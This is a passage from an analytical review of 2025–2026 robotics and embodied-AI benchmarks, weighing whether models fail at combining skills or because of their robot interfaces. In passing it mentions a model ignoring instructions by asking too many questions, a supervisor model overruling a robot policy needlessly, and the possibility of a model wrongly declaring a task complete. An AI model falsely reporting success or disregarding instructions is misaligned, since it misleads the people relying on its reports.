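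Weak individual skills could therefore produce very low scores on combined tasks, even if combining them added no difficulty. If a job required six skills and a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each, it would complete fewer than 5 per cent of jobs. GPT-5 scored 61 per cent at predicting the next action and 70 per cent at pointing to ordinary objects, so 60 per cent is not an unfairly low assumption.

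BEAR also contains 35 longer episodes in a simulated home, each split into steps that correspond to the separate skills. Qi and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the model answers every step correctly. For putting an apple in the sink, six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores give this product:

0.49 × 0.645 × 0.401 × 0.44 × 0.55 × 0.667 ≈ 0.02

The model nevertheless got 31.4 per cent of the episodes right, or 11 out of 35. It looks as if the model did better when combining abilities than its separate scores would predict, but the figures are hard to trust. DeepSeek-VL-7B, a much weaker model, completed seven episodes, even though the same calculation gives it less than one chance in a thousand of completing each one. The paper also lists a 25 per cent chance of success by guessing, which fits a single question with four options but not a chain of questions. Either the questions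 in the episodes were much easier than the separate ones, or the scoring was less strict than the paper describes.

The episodes would in any case be a poor test of coordination. The model answers questions about steps that Qi and colleagues prepared in advance, so its mistakes don't change what happens next. For example, it doesn't end up in the wrong room after giving a wrong answer about the path.

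BEAR is more useful for showing which abilities are weak. In the longer episodes, perception and spatial reasoning accounted for 88 per cent of GPT-4o's failures. Across the fourteen skills, 54.8 per cent of its errors were perceptual, 22.4 per cent were reasoning errors, and the rest were mixed. Qi and colleagues then gave GPT-5 software tools for locating objects, estimating depth and recording how objects relate to each other, which raised its average score by 9.12 points. Similar tools also helped models move objects in a simulator and with a real robot arm. We would expect these gains if small errors multiply, but strengthening a weak ability would also help a model that had trouble coordinating its abilities.

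### Newer models in VABench

The models in these studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In September 2026, *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In its fourteen types of task, models control one or two simulated robot arms, for example to grasp a bottle, put a cube in a bowl or strike a block with a hammer. Each model attempted the same twenty scenes per task type three times, making 840 attempts per model.

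In VABench, a model first watches a video of the task and writes a summary. It then chooses camera views and specifies movements in millimetres and degrees, while ordinary software works out how the robot's joints should move. EmbodiedBench's manipulation tasks provide labelled objects and their coordinates, but VABench provides neither, so the model has to judge distances from pictures. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max had the highest average success rate, at 53.9 per cent, followed by Opus 5 at 52.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.6 per cent. These scores are too close to rank the models reliably.

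All three models located the target in every attempt, yet they completed only about half the tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues rightly conclude that finding an object does not guarantee handling it successfully. But this does not show a cost of coordination, because other parts of the job were less reliable. Human judges watched one full run per model and marked nine kinds of behaviour, six of which apply to every attempt:

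- locating the target
- looking for useful views
- judging where the robot is in relation to the object
- understanding what kind of movement the task needs
- planning the movement
- checking details before contact

Multiplying each model's six scores gives the following results.

| Model | Product of the six scores | Actual success in the same run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 42% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 54.3% |
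| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 56.1% |

All three models did better than the product of their six scores. But those scores probably rise and fall together because they come from the same attempts, and a model can sometimes succeed without checking every detail. The comparison is therefore too lenient to rule out that combining abilities is harder than using each one separately, though the scores provide no evidence that it is.

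#### Five objects in a basket

A harder task in VABench is to put five objects in a basket. Qwen3.8-max placed 61 objects out of a possible 100 but never placed all five in any of its twenty attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol placed 53 and also completed none. If each placement were independent, Qwen3.8-max would succeed with probability:

0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08

That would mean one or two complete successes in twenty attempts, and a 17 per cent chance of none. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of none is 43 per cent. The chance that both models would fail every time is about 7 per cent, which suggests that combining abilities is harder than using each one separately, but the result could still be luck.

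A limit on the number of actions could also explain the pattern. If a model placed about three objects in each attempt and then ran out of actions, it would have around 60 placements and no complete success, however well it coordinated. Counting the objects placed in each attempt and the attempts that ended at the limit could distinguish the two explanations.

#### Tasks for two hands

The most striking failures involve two hands. The three leading models grasped a cube with one hand in 77 to 83 per cent of attempts, but no model succeeded at a task in which one robot hand has to lift a block, hold it upright and pass it to the other. A scripted expert completed that task in all twenty scenes. In another task, both hands must lift a pot by its handles, and there was only one success across all twelve models and three runs.

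This result is the best evidence in these studies that combining actions is difficult in itself, but it is not proof, because a handover involves more than two grasps. Zero successes in sixty attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent, which is also the rate expected from a task with five stages that each succeed 55 per cent of the time. Turning a block upright or gripping a pot handle may also be much harder than grasping a cube. Testing each hand's part separately, with the same block and pot, would show whether the difficulty lies in combining them.

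#### Looking and recovering

VABench offers clearer evidence about how much it matters that models can choose where to look. Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced four models' camera controls with five fixed views at each step. Qwen3.8-max's success rate fell from 57.5 to 27.9 per cent, and the other three models also did much worse. Qwen3.8-max's success rate at putting a cube in a bowl fell from 85 to 5 per cent, but it did slightly better at pressing a bell with the fixed views.

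A separate vision test that supplies all the pictures would not measure this ability to choose useful views. The experiment does not show exactly why choosing views helps. Five pictures at once may distract a model, and the camera controls also allow small adjustments that the fixed views do not.

Recovery from mistakes is another ability that matters only when actions have consequences. Qwen3.8-max noticed errors in 73.6 per cent of the attempts that contained one, but corrected them during the attempt in only 46.7 per cent. If a model with 95 per cent reliability per step repaired individual mistakes at that same 46.7 per cent rate, it would complete 72 per cent of twelve-step jobs, compared with 97 per cent in the best case. Recovery from mistakes may account for much of the difference between models that complete a task such as setting the table and models that fail.

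### Picture questions in unseen homes

OpenAI's o3 scores 67.7 on a ranking for unfamiliar homes from BIGAI, the group behind the Tong Test, and people score 74.7. That result seems much more favourable than o3's score of only 22.88 on BIGAI's ranking for the eight household tasks of 2025.

*Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that explores a home and records pictures along with the positions and names of objects. The software turns these records into tasks, then recombines parts of those tasks to make more. For example, it can change a search for a named object into a search for an object shown in a picture. In ten new homes, it produced 87,876 tasks in two rounds.

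The ranking uses a sample of 848 tasks of seven types, all about pictures. None requires a model to move through the home or handle anything. Seven people provided the human baseline.

| Picture task | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Counting real objects | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| Counting reflections in mirrors | 98.0 | 83.0 |
| Deciding whether an object is in view | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| Naming an object | 42.0 | 74.5 |
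| Marking an object's position | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| Counting patterns | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Identifying how objects relate | 94.0 | 89.0 |
| **Mean** | **67.7** | **74.7** |

The mirror questions make the gap between o3 and people look smaller than it is. Most scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero, but people often counted the real objects instead of the reflections. The models followed the wording more literally. Without these questions, o3 averages 62.6 and people 73.4, a gap of almost 11 points instead of 7.

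The average also combines very different results. People were far better than models at naming objects but slightly worse at identifying relations between them. People still named only about three quarters of the objects correctly, so some pictures or labels may have been unclear. A low human score limits how far people can outscore models.

The fall from 67.7 to 22.88 can't be attributed simply to combining abilities. The seven picture tasks mostly test separate abilities, but they don't cover everything the eight household tasks require, such as planning, building and remembering what remains to be done. The results do suggest that a model can do fairly well at questions about an unfamiliar home and still be unable to do jobs there. In SpatialWorld, GPT-5 solved none of the 127 single-agent tasks set in automatically generated houses.

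He and colleagues did test action separately, with 100 navigation tasks for two older models. Each model had ten steps to find a target. GPT-4o succeeded in 62 per cent of tasks and OpenAI's o1 in 38 per cent. GPT-4o's result was higher than its average of 53.6 on the picture questions. There was no human baseline.

He and colleagues describe failures by o1 that resemble a coordination problem. The model often moved away from the target even after it had been spotted, and they put its rate of neglecting the target at 72 per cent. If o1 recognised the target and still moved away, seeing was not the problem, but the target may have been in the picture without o1 recognising it. GPT-4o's rate was only 8 per cent, so the two models did not share this weakness.

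### How far the difficulty has been shown

None of these benchmarks establishes that combining abilities is harder than their separate difficulty would suggest. Where we can roughly multiply the success rates for the separate abilities, the models' composite scores mostly match or exceed the result, so compounding errors could explain most of the low composite scores. The two-handed tasks and o1's neglect of visible targets are the best evidence that combining abilities adds difficulty, but neither comes with a matched test of the separate abilities.

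There is stronger evidence that whole jobs require abilities that ordinary tests of vision, language or reasoning leave out, including choosing where to look, recovering from a mistake and recognising when the job is finished. This is a reason to use composite tasks, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in coordination. Testers could also measure these abilities one at a time and add them to a list like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

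An experiment could settle whether combining abilities is harder by testing a model on the same jobs in the same homes under two conditions. In the first, the model would attempt each step separately, with the earlier steps already done correctly. In the second, it would do the whole job from the beginning. Testers would give it enough actions to finish and allow the same retries in both conditions. For each home, they would multiply the success rates of the steps and compare the product with the success rate for the whole job, so that differences in difficulty between homes would not distort the result. With 100 attempts at a job that should succeed about half the time, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large drop in success from combining the steps but not a small one.

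The experiment would need current models. The SpatialWorld project page lists the original fifteen models, the best model in BEAR is GPT-5, and the newest models in VABench are GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether models released from September 2026 onward still lose track of long tasks.

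## Does a failure belong to the model or to its connection to the robot?

A model that controls a robot receives only the pictures its designers send and can make only the movements their commands allow. If the camera points at the ceiling, even a very capable model will fail to set the table. A low score therefore counts against a model only if a capable agent could have done well with the same pictures, commands and time. The 2025 home test of seventeen models did not include a check for this, which is one reason its scores are hard to interpret.

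### Two controls

One way to check is to give a person the same pictures, commands and time limit as the model. If the person succeeds, the pictures contain enough information and the commands allow enough movement, so a model that fails lacks something the person has. If the person also fails, the model's failure is weak evidence about its intelligence. Fu and colleagues ran a control of this kind, in which seven of them wrote robot programs using the same commands as the models.

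Testers can also take the target's true position from the simulator's files and give it to a simple script that moves the robot there. If the script succeeds, the task is physically possible and the commands are good enough for an agent that knows where to go. VABench's scripted expert for the two-handed handover was a control of this kind. But the script's success doesn't show that the task can be done from the camera picture alone, where a teapot might hide the cup the robot has to reach.

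| Person with the same pictures and commands | Program with the right answer | Likely source of a model's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model |
| Fails | Succeeds | The pictures, or commands that people can't use well |
| Fails | Fails | The robot, the commands or the task itself |

The comparison with a human control is never perfectly fair. A machine can use lists of coordinates more easily than a person can, but the person has decades of practice in real rooms. Supporters of household tests would consider that practice fair, because they want to know whether a machine can match people as they are.

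Experimenters can also keep the same model and change one part of its connection to the robot, for instance by marking the block the robot should pick up. If the score rises sharply, the model had failed partly because it lacked that help.

### People and models pass the butter

The clearest comparison with humans comes from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings. Models steered a small wheeled robot through an office to deliver butter. The robot has a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so a person puts the butter on its tray. Standard software builds the map, plans short routes and avoids obstacles. The model chooses commands such as driving a certain distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, waiting, or sending a message. The task therefore involves almost no fine motor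 control.

Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people then steered the robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Tell which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left his desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
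| Wait until the recipient confirms he has the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in legs of at most four metres | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| **Mean** | **40%** | **37%** | **30%** | **95%** |

The human percentages are consistent with each person attempting each task once, which would make 17 successes in 18 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts and Opus 4.1 in 11. These samples are too small to show which of the two models is better, but there is little doubt that people did better than both. The models had an advantage, because Sharrock and colleagues designed the interface for them. When models succeeded, they finished faster than people.

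The waiting task is an exception, because some of the models' failures on it may be due to the set-up. To pass, the operator had to use the wait command until the pickup or state that the robot would wait for confirmation, so a person who waited without doing either might have failed. Sharrock and colleagues accept that their way of communicating caused difficulties even for people. The set-up does not explain the failures at the empty desk, where all three people noticed that the recipient was missing but the six models failed in all thirty attempts.

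Different models failed for different reasons. GPT-5 mostly misread images, Grok 4 had trouble with maps, and Llama 4 Maverick misused its tools and could not make small movements accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were weakest at social understanding. Grok 4 once drove off to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned to get a better view, lost sight of the packages and gave up.

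The connection can also produce a success that doesn't reflect the model's ability. Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent at reaching the kitchen in short stages, which Sharrock and colleagues put down to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring the walls, and their failed attempts made the robot drift round a corner until the kitchen was within range.

Other problems came from missing information or broken equipment. Models tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. In early trials, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could not have fixed the dock, so its failure to recharge is not evidence that it lacked ability. But it responded oddly, filling pages with mock emergency reports and a musical about docking, which newer models did not do.

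Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially for reasoning about physical settings. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27 per cent), compared with 12 of 30 (40 per cent) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training produced no visible gain in this test, but the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that the training did harm. The speed of Gemini ER 1.5 suggests that Google built it on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison may also be between models of different sizes. Three of its five failures at the whole delivery came from asking too many questions, although the instructions had told it not to.

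All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The scores show that most of the gap came from those models rather than their commands, but they don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

### Giving a program the right target

*GEOMIND* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) used the other control. The benchmark simulates a robot arm at a table with blocks. In twelve of the twenty basic tasks, the arm only has to bring its hand within six centimetres of the right block and hold still for a second. The instruction might be to go to the second cube from the left, or to the cube that started in the middle before the cubes changed places. In the other eight tasks, the arm already holds a cube and must put it somewhere, such as midway between two others. Many of the cubes look identical, so the agent has to choose by position.

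Each agent made 48 attempts per task. The best one, a VLA called InternVLA-M1, succeeded in 26.4 per cent of its attempts. (Its scores for the separate types of task imply about 24 per cent, but the difference hardly matters here.) A script that received the true targets succeeded in 99.3 per cent, so this arm can do the tasks almost every time when the system controlling it has the correct targets.

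This comparison is most informative for the general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into two existing frameworks, in which the model picks the target from the pictures and a scripted routine moves the arm. These systems scored between 4.0 and 16.9 per cent. The control also used scripted movement, so most of their failures must have arisen earlier, in getting from the picture to the coordinates. Either the model chose the wrong block, or the framework converted the right choice into the wrong coordinates. Having people choose targets from the same small pictures would help to separate these explanations, but nobody did this.

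#### What a cue changed

The VLAs control the arm themselves, so they can fail either at choosing the target or at reaching it. Wang and colleagues gave one of them, π0.5, the name of the target and a visual cue, and changed nothing else. Its success rate rose from 11.3 to 39.2 per cent. One way to divide up the blame is by subtraction:

(39.2 − 11.3) / (99.3 − 11.3) ≈ 0.32

On this calculation, finding the target accounts for about a third of the gap between π0.5 and the script. But success requires both finding and reaching, so multiplication is a more natural way to combine them. Suppose that the cue removes all doubt about the target, and that whether π0.5 finds a target has no bearing on whether it can reach it. Then it reaches a known target 39.2 per cent of the time, and:

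P(finds the target) = 0.113 / 0.392 ≈ 0.29

Finding is now the weaker of the two abilities. The same figures can be used to emphasise either one, so a statement that perception causes a certain share of failures should include the calculation. The starting figure is also slightly uncertain, since the main results list 12.5 per cent for π0.5 and 11.3 per cent for its predecessor, π0.

Even with the cue, π0.5 failed more than 60 per cent of the time at tasks that mostly require moving a hand to a marked block. The connection to the robot may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 with the gripper fixed and the hand unable to turn. That matters little for reaching a cube, but an arm that can't open its gripper will struggle to release a cube onto a block. Every VLA also needed a multiplier, between 0.2 and 5, to convert its output into movements of suitable size. None of the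 models had been trained on the benchmark.

In the tasks that depend on remembering where a cube started, the cubes finish moving before the VLA's turn begins, and the inputs Wang and colleagues list for it include only current pictures and the state of the arm. Unless a VLA stores earlier pictures itself, it has no information about which of several identical cubes started in the middle. The best score on this type of task was 37.5 per cent. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time if there were three cubes to choose from.

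### One set of models with many connections

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risky capabilities of AI models, varied the connection much more widely. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies in July 2026. The models controlled simple devices such as a pendulum and a pinball machine, as well as a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and a robot arm with 7. The team simulated all of them and also tested the four-legged robot in a real office. Each model made 35 attempts in most settings and 200 in the main tests of the arm.

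| What the model supplies | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forces for each joint | Four-legged robot | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not make it stand up |
| A Python program that controls the joints | Four-legged robot | The strongest models balanced it for almost two seconds |
| Forces, a program, or a controller trained by the model | Humanoid | No model ever got it up from the floor |
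| Movements of the hand | Arm | Full success in 0 to 5.5% of attempts |
| Speed and direction for a trained walking controller | Four-legged robot | Up to 54 points out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Approval or correction of a VLA's movements | Arm | Far better than moving the hand directly, but worse than the VLA alone |

The study shows how much a single model's score depends on its connection to the robot. It included no human baseline, so it cannot show which of these tasks a person could do through the same commands.

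#### Eighty-three commands a second

A legged robot falls over unless its controller corrects its balance almost continuously. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control needs a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

To keep the model's slow responses from determining every result, the team paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. The simulated robot then moved for a fraction of a second before the next pause. At 83 commands a second, two seconds of balancing would take 166 decisions, or seven to fourteen minutes of the model's time. The scores are therefore an upper limit on what the same models could do if they answered fast enough, and can't be used to predict how a real robot would have behaved.

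A model can also get around the delay by writing a program, which runs at full speed without waiting for the model. This helped with the four-legged robot but not with getting the humanoid off the floor, so slow replies can't explain the humanoid's failure. The models lacked either the right forces to apply or a way to find them.

These failures don't show that the models lacked general intelligence. A person who had to choose 29 forces dozens of times a second would probably fail too, even if the simulator paused for as long as she needed. People stand up without knowing what forces their muscles apply. Failure at this level is therefore much better evidence about a model's motor control than about its general intelligence.

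#### Eleven successes in two hundred

The arm is a better test because nothing falls over while the model chooses its next movement. The forty tasks take place in simulated kitchens and include putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model receives pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates, and then chooses the gripper's next movement. According to the appendix, the simulator kept running between commands in these tasks, although the main text describes it as paused. The difference should be small, since the arm is bolted down and the objects around it stay put.

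Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 complete successes in 200 attempts (5.5 per cent). Several models had none. Newer models more often reached, touched and grasped the right object before something went wrong, so their partial progress rose faster than their success rate.

For this task, the study has something close to a third control in MolmoAct, a VLA trained for robot arms. It worked on the same tasks with similar inputs and the same kind of commands, and on its own it did much better than any general-purpose model. Unlike the script in GeoMind, MolmoAct has to use the camera, so the pictures and commands must be good enough for an agent with the right training. This doesn't show whether they are good enough for an intelligent beginner. The fairest comparison would be a person trying the arm for the first time, with still pictures and seven numbers per movement.

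#### A cursor and a compass

Berman and colleagues then gave the models extra help. One aid was a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to find out which object lay under it and how far away that object was. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in fifty attempts (6 per cent) to 16 (32 per cent). The other models also improved considerably.

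The models could use a distance when they received it as a number for one chosen point, but they could not read it reliably from a picture. Coloured depth maps and pictures with every object labelled made almost no difference, although they contain much the same information. This weakness was in the models, although a better connection to the robot made up for it.

The same pattern appeared when models steered the four-legged robot through a trained walking controller. Telling them the robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration. Adding a view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The models were mostly losing track of where the robot was. In one task, they had to plan a whole route from a map and carry it out without a camera. They learned to get through a simple L-shaped corridor after a few practice runs, but Mythos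 Preview and Opus 4.7 failed a harder course every time, even after twenty practice runs.

The models made similar mistakes in the real office. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. Opus 4.6 noted that a rubbish bin was to the left of a guide mark on its screen, concluded that the way was clear and walked into the bin. No model completed a lap of the office corridors, whatever aids it had. These trials were few and informal, and Berman and colleagues don't report having a person try the lap through the same camera. That comparison would be easy to run, and most people who have driven a remote-controlled car would expect to complete the lap.

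#### Supervising a trained robot model

In the last set-up, MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the general-purpose model accepted, changed or replaced it. Every general-purpose model did far better this way than when it moved the hand by itself, but worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. On familiar tasks, then, adding a general-purpose model lowered MolmoAct's success rate, even though the combined rate might look good on its own.

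Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often, in cases where doing nothing would have worked. It misjudged when to trust a tool, a failure that has little to do with perception or commands. A purely cognitive definition of AGI would also count the ability to make that judgment.

Berman and colleagues then built three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed by itself. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. The supervising model must therefore have added something essential to each success, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 36 attempts per model. Older Claude models kept following MolmoAct about as closely as before, although its proposals no longer worked.

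### A humanoid that tidies a kitchen

Anthropic reported that no model in its study could get a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid off the floor. Two months later, a real G1 at Stanford was tidying a kitchen under the direction of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *HomeBody*). The robot stayed upright because ready-made skills did the walking and handling, and Astra chose among them, not because Astra is newer than the models Anthropic tested.

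The system works in three stages:

1. The robot explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where it should go, and the system stores phone video, depth pictures, laser scans and the robot's positions.
2. Astra uses these records to build a 3D copy of the room in a simulator.
3. A person makes a request. Astra picks a skill and a target, receives the result and decides what to do next. The skills are walking to a place, picking up, putting down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

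In one task, the robot gathers coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another, a person asks for medicine that is out of view. The system finds the right drawer from its stored views, and the robot opens it, hands over the medicine and throws away a carton.

Huh and colleagues write that the robot had never seen this kitchen before and that nobody trained it for the room. This is a real form of transfer, but the robot got a tour of the kitchen before starting work. In Hall's coffee test, by contrast, the robot has to find the kitchen and the equipment while already working for the householder.

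The videos of the two tasks come without a number of attempts or a success rate, so they show that the system can do both tasks but not how often it succeeds. The clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer is sped up four to fourteen times, so the robot is slow at this task.

### Whose ability does a success show?

Astra interpreted the requests correctly, chose where to look and put the steps in order. The skills found a grip, hooked the drawer handle, kept the robot upright and retried some movements that failed. The engineers decided which skills a kitchen robot would need. Only the whole system's performance matters for judging whether this robot would be useful at home, but judging whether Astra is generally intelligent requires separating its contribution from those of the skills and the engineers.

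Companies already divide the work in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that the robot maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus. Tests of the newest models also divide the work this way. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), software called Agent2Act checks each action a model proposes and converts it into robot commands. Such a check can block a mistake that would have broken a cup and give the model another try. The benchmark does at least check whether the task is complete without relying on the model's own report, so a model gains nothing by wrongly declaring success.

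*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* gives models more of the decisions. The model controls a drone and gets its list of available actions only from the prompt. Small open models navigated well but often broke the rules for issuing commands or failed to stop at the right time. These two failures should be treated differently, because a few lines of software can repair a badly written command without adding any intelligence, but a program that decides when the job is finished does part of the model's thinking for it.

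The most reliable way to assign credit is to replace one part and leave the rest. HomeBody is well suited to this because its designers made the model replaceable. Running the same requests many times with other decision-makers would show what Astra contributes:

- **A fixed script.** If a simple list of steps does as well, the skills and the map deserve most of the credit.
- **An older model.** If GPT-5 does much worse with the same skills and map, the difference belongs to Astra.
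- **A person.** If someone choosing from the same menu succeeds where Astra fails, Astra's failures are its own. If she fails at the same points, the skills need work.

A team of people can also provide the standard. In Drone-Bench, a surveillance test with a flying drone, Anthropic and Andon Labs compared models with a team that had AI's help in writing the control programs. A model completes a task if it does at least as well as the team did. This standard shows that the equipment can do the job, but not what people could do without AI.

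Some would object to dividing the credit between the model and the robot's skill library. A person's spinal cord and cerebellum handle her balance while she thinks about the task, and we don't consider her less intelligent for it. On this view, the skill library is the robot's motor system, and a model that directs it well has done the part that requires intelligence. This is a good reason to test general intelligence with high-level commands rather than joint forces.

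The comparison fails when a job needs a movement that isn't in the library. A person works out how to open an unfamiliar kind of jar and can do it next time. HomeBody has no skill for unscrewing a lid, so somebody would have to add one. A model that could extend its own library would deserve far more of the credit. Berman and colleagues tested this by giving models up to four hours and a simulator in which to train new controllers for the legged robots. The stronger models produced controllers that could get the four-legged robot to its feet, but none managed this for the humanoid.

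## What general-purpose models can do as robot controllers

A VLA that controls a robot arm well is doing what it was trained to do. GPT, Claude and Gemini models are built mainly for text, code and pictures, so if one of them can control the same arm without having been trained for it, that is good evidence of generality. By late 2026 several of these models could control an arm for some tasks, but it is less clear that they had no training for such work.

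### Project Fetch

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no expertise in robotics to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's leading model, and the other had only the internet. The teams had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and laser scanner, write a program to steer the robot, track its path, detect the ball and make the robot retrieve it without a human driver. The team with Claude got more done in less time. Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot.

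In the second phase, which Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first request, approved the model's commands and told it when to move on.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | under 10 min |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

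These four tasks are mostly programming tasks that involve a robot. The human teams lost time choosing between ways of reading the robot's sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly picked one that worked. The result shows how much the model's programming had improved, and it would look much the same if the robot were replaced with another device, such as a printer.

Fetching the ball is a physical task because the ball rolls and the robot has to correct each nudge with the next. People who steered the robot with a handheld controller managed it after some practice. Opus 4.7 wrote a program that moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but without enough control to bring it back. The employees who tried to program this step had also failed, and only a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. Opus 4.7 was therefore no worse than novices at programming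 the fetch, but it did not match people who steered the robot by hand.

Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and attribute the progress to general scaling. In that case skill did transfer to robotics, but it was mainly skill at writing code. Berman and colleagues found that when Anthropic tested models on moving an arm directly that July, the best one completed 5.5 per cent of its attempts.

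### A block, a puzzle piece and a bridge

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of the model using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model looked at the camera record of each attempt before starting the next, and Williams calls the fifth painting astonishingly good. Because an employee chose the video, it shows that the model can do this but not how often it succeeds.

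Robocurve, a group that tests AI models on robots, connected Astra to a pair of real robot arms and asked it to put a red block in a bowl. According to Huxiu, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8. Astra then had to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot and succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. It usually found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it close to the slot, but failed over the last few millimetres.

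With only twenty attempts per task, the success rates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 75 to almost 100 per cent for the block and from about 1 to 32 per cent for the puzzle piece. These intervals are far apart, so the difference between the tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. A block placed several centimetres off can still land in the bowl, but a puzzle piece that far off misses its slot.

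Other early trials suggest that only part of the improvement came from the new model. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) summarises tests in which Jia and colleagues let Astra write programs for the arms as well as name positions. Astra succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembly, throwing at a target and folding a towel. But in one assembly task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also succeeded every time. Roboticists were trying more and better ways to connect models to robots that autumn, and some older models were more capable than earlier tests had suggested.

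### First place on RoboDojo

The claim that a general-purpose model had overtaken specialised ones comes from tests on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2025 home test, ran Astra 50 times on each task. Astra controlled the arms without a trained robot model in between. It received three camera images and the arms' positions, specified the next position for each hand, and had 100 turns. It had no ready-made command for picking up objects and no depth measurements.

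Astra completed 472 of the 2,100 trials. It scored 22.48 per cent on the benchmark's average, which gives five categories equal weight, and ranked above all 40 robot models on the public board. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 per cent with the same commands and pictures. Only the model changed, so the commands and pictures cannot explain the difference.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 (best robot model) | GPT-5.5 |
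|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** | **0.9%** |

DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five categories, and Astra leads overall only because of the "Open" tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would average 23.7 per cent and Astra 20.4. *RoboDojo* (2026), the benchmark paper, explains that the Open tasks require skills the robot models were trained on, but under new kinds of instruction. They therefore test transfer, and DM0.5, the specialised model, almost always failed them. Someone who wants a robot to do a known job precisely would conclude from the same results that DM0.5 is better.

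The contrast is sharper in individual tasks. Astra arranged blocks to form the largest number in 60 per cent of trials, against 4.7 per cent for the best robot model, and used blocks to solve an equation in 40 per cent, a task no robot model completed. It never completed a mahjong task that one robot model completed 90 per cent of the time, although a recording shows it choosing the correct tile. It built a tower in only 2 per cent of trials, against 78.7 per cent for a robot model, and in one trial it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block.

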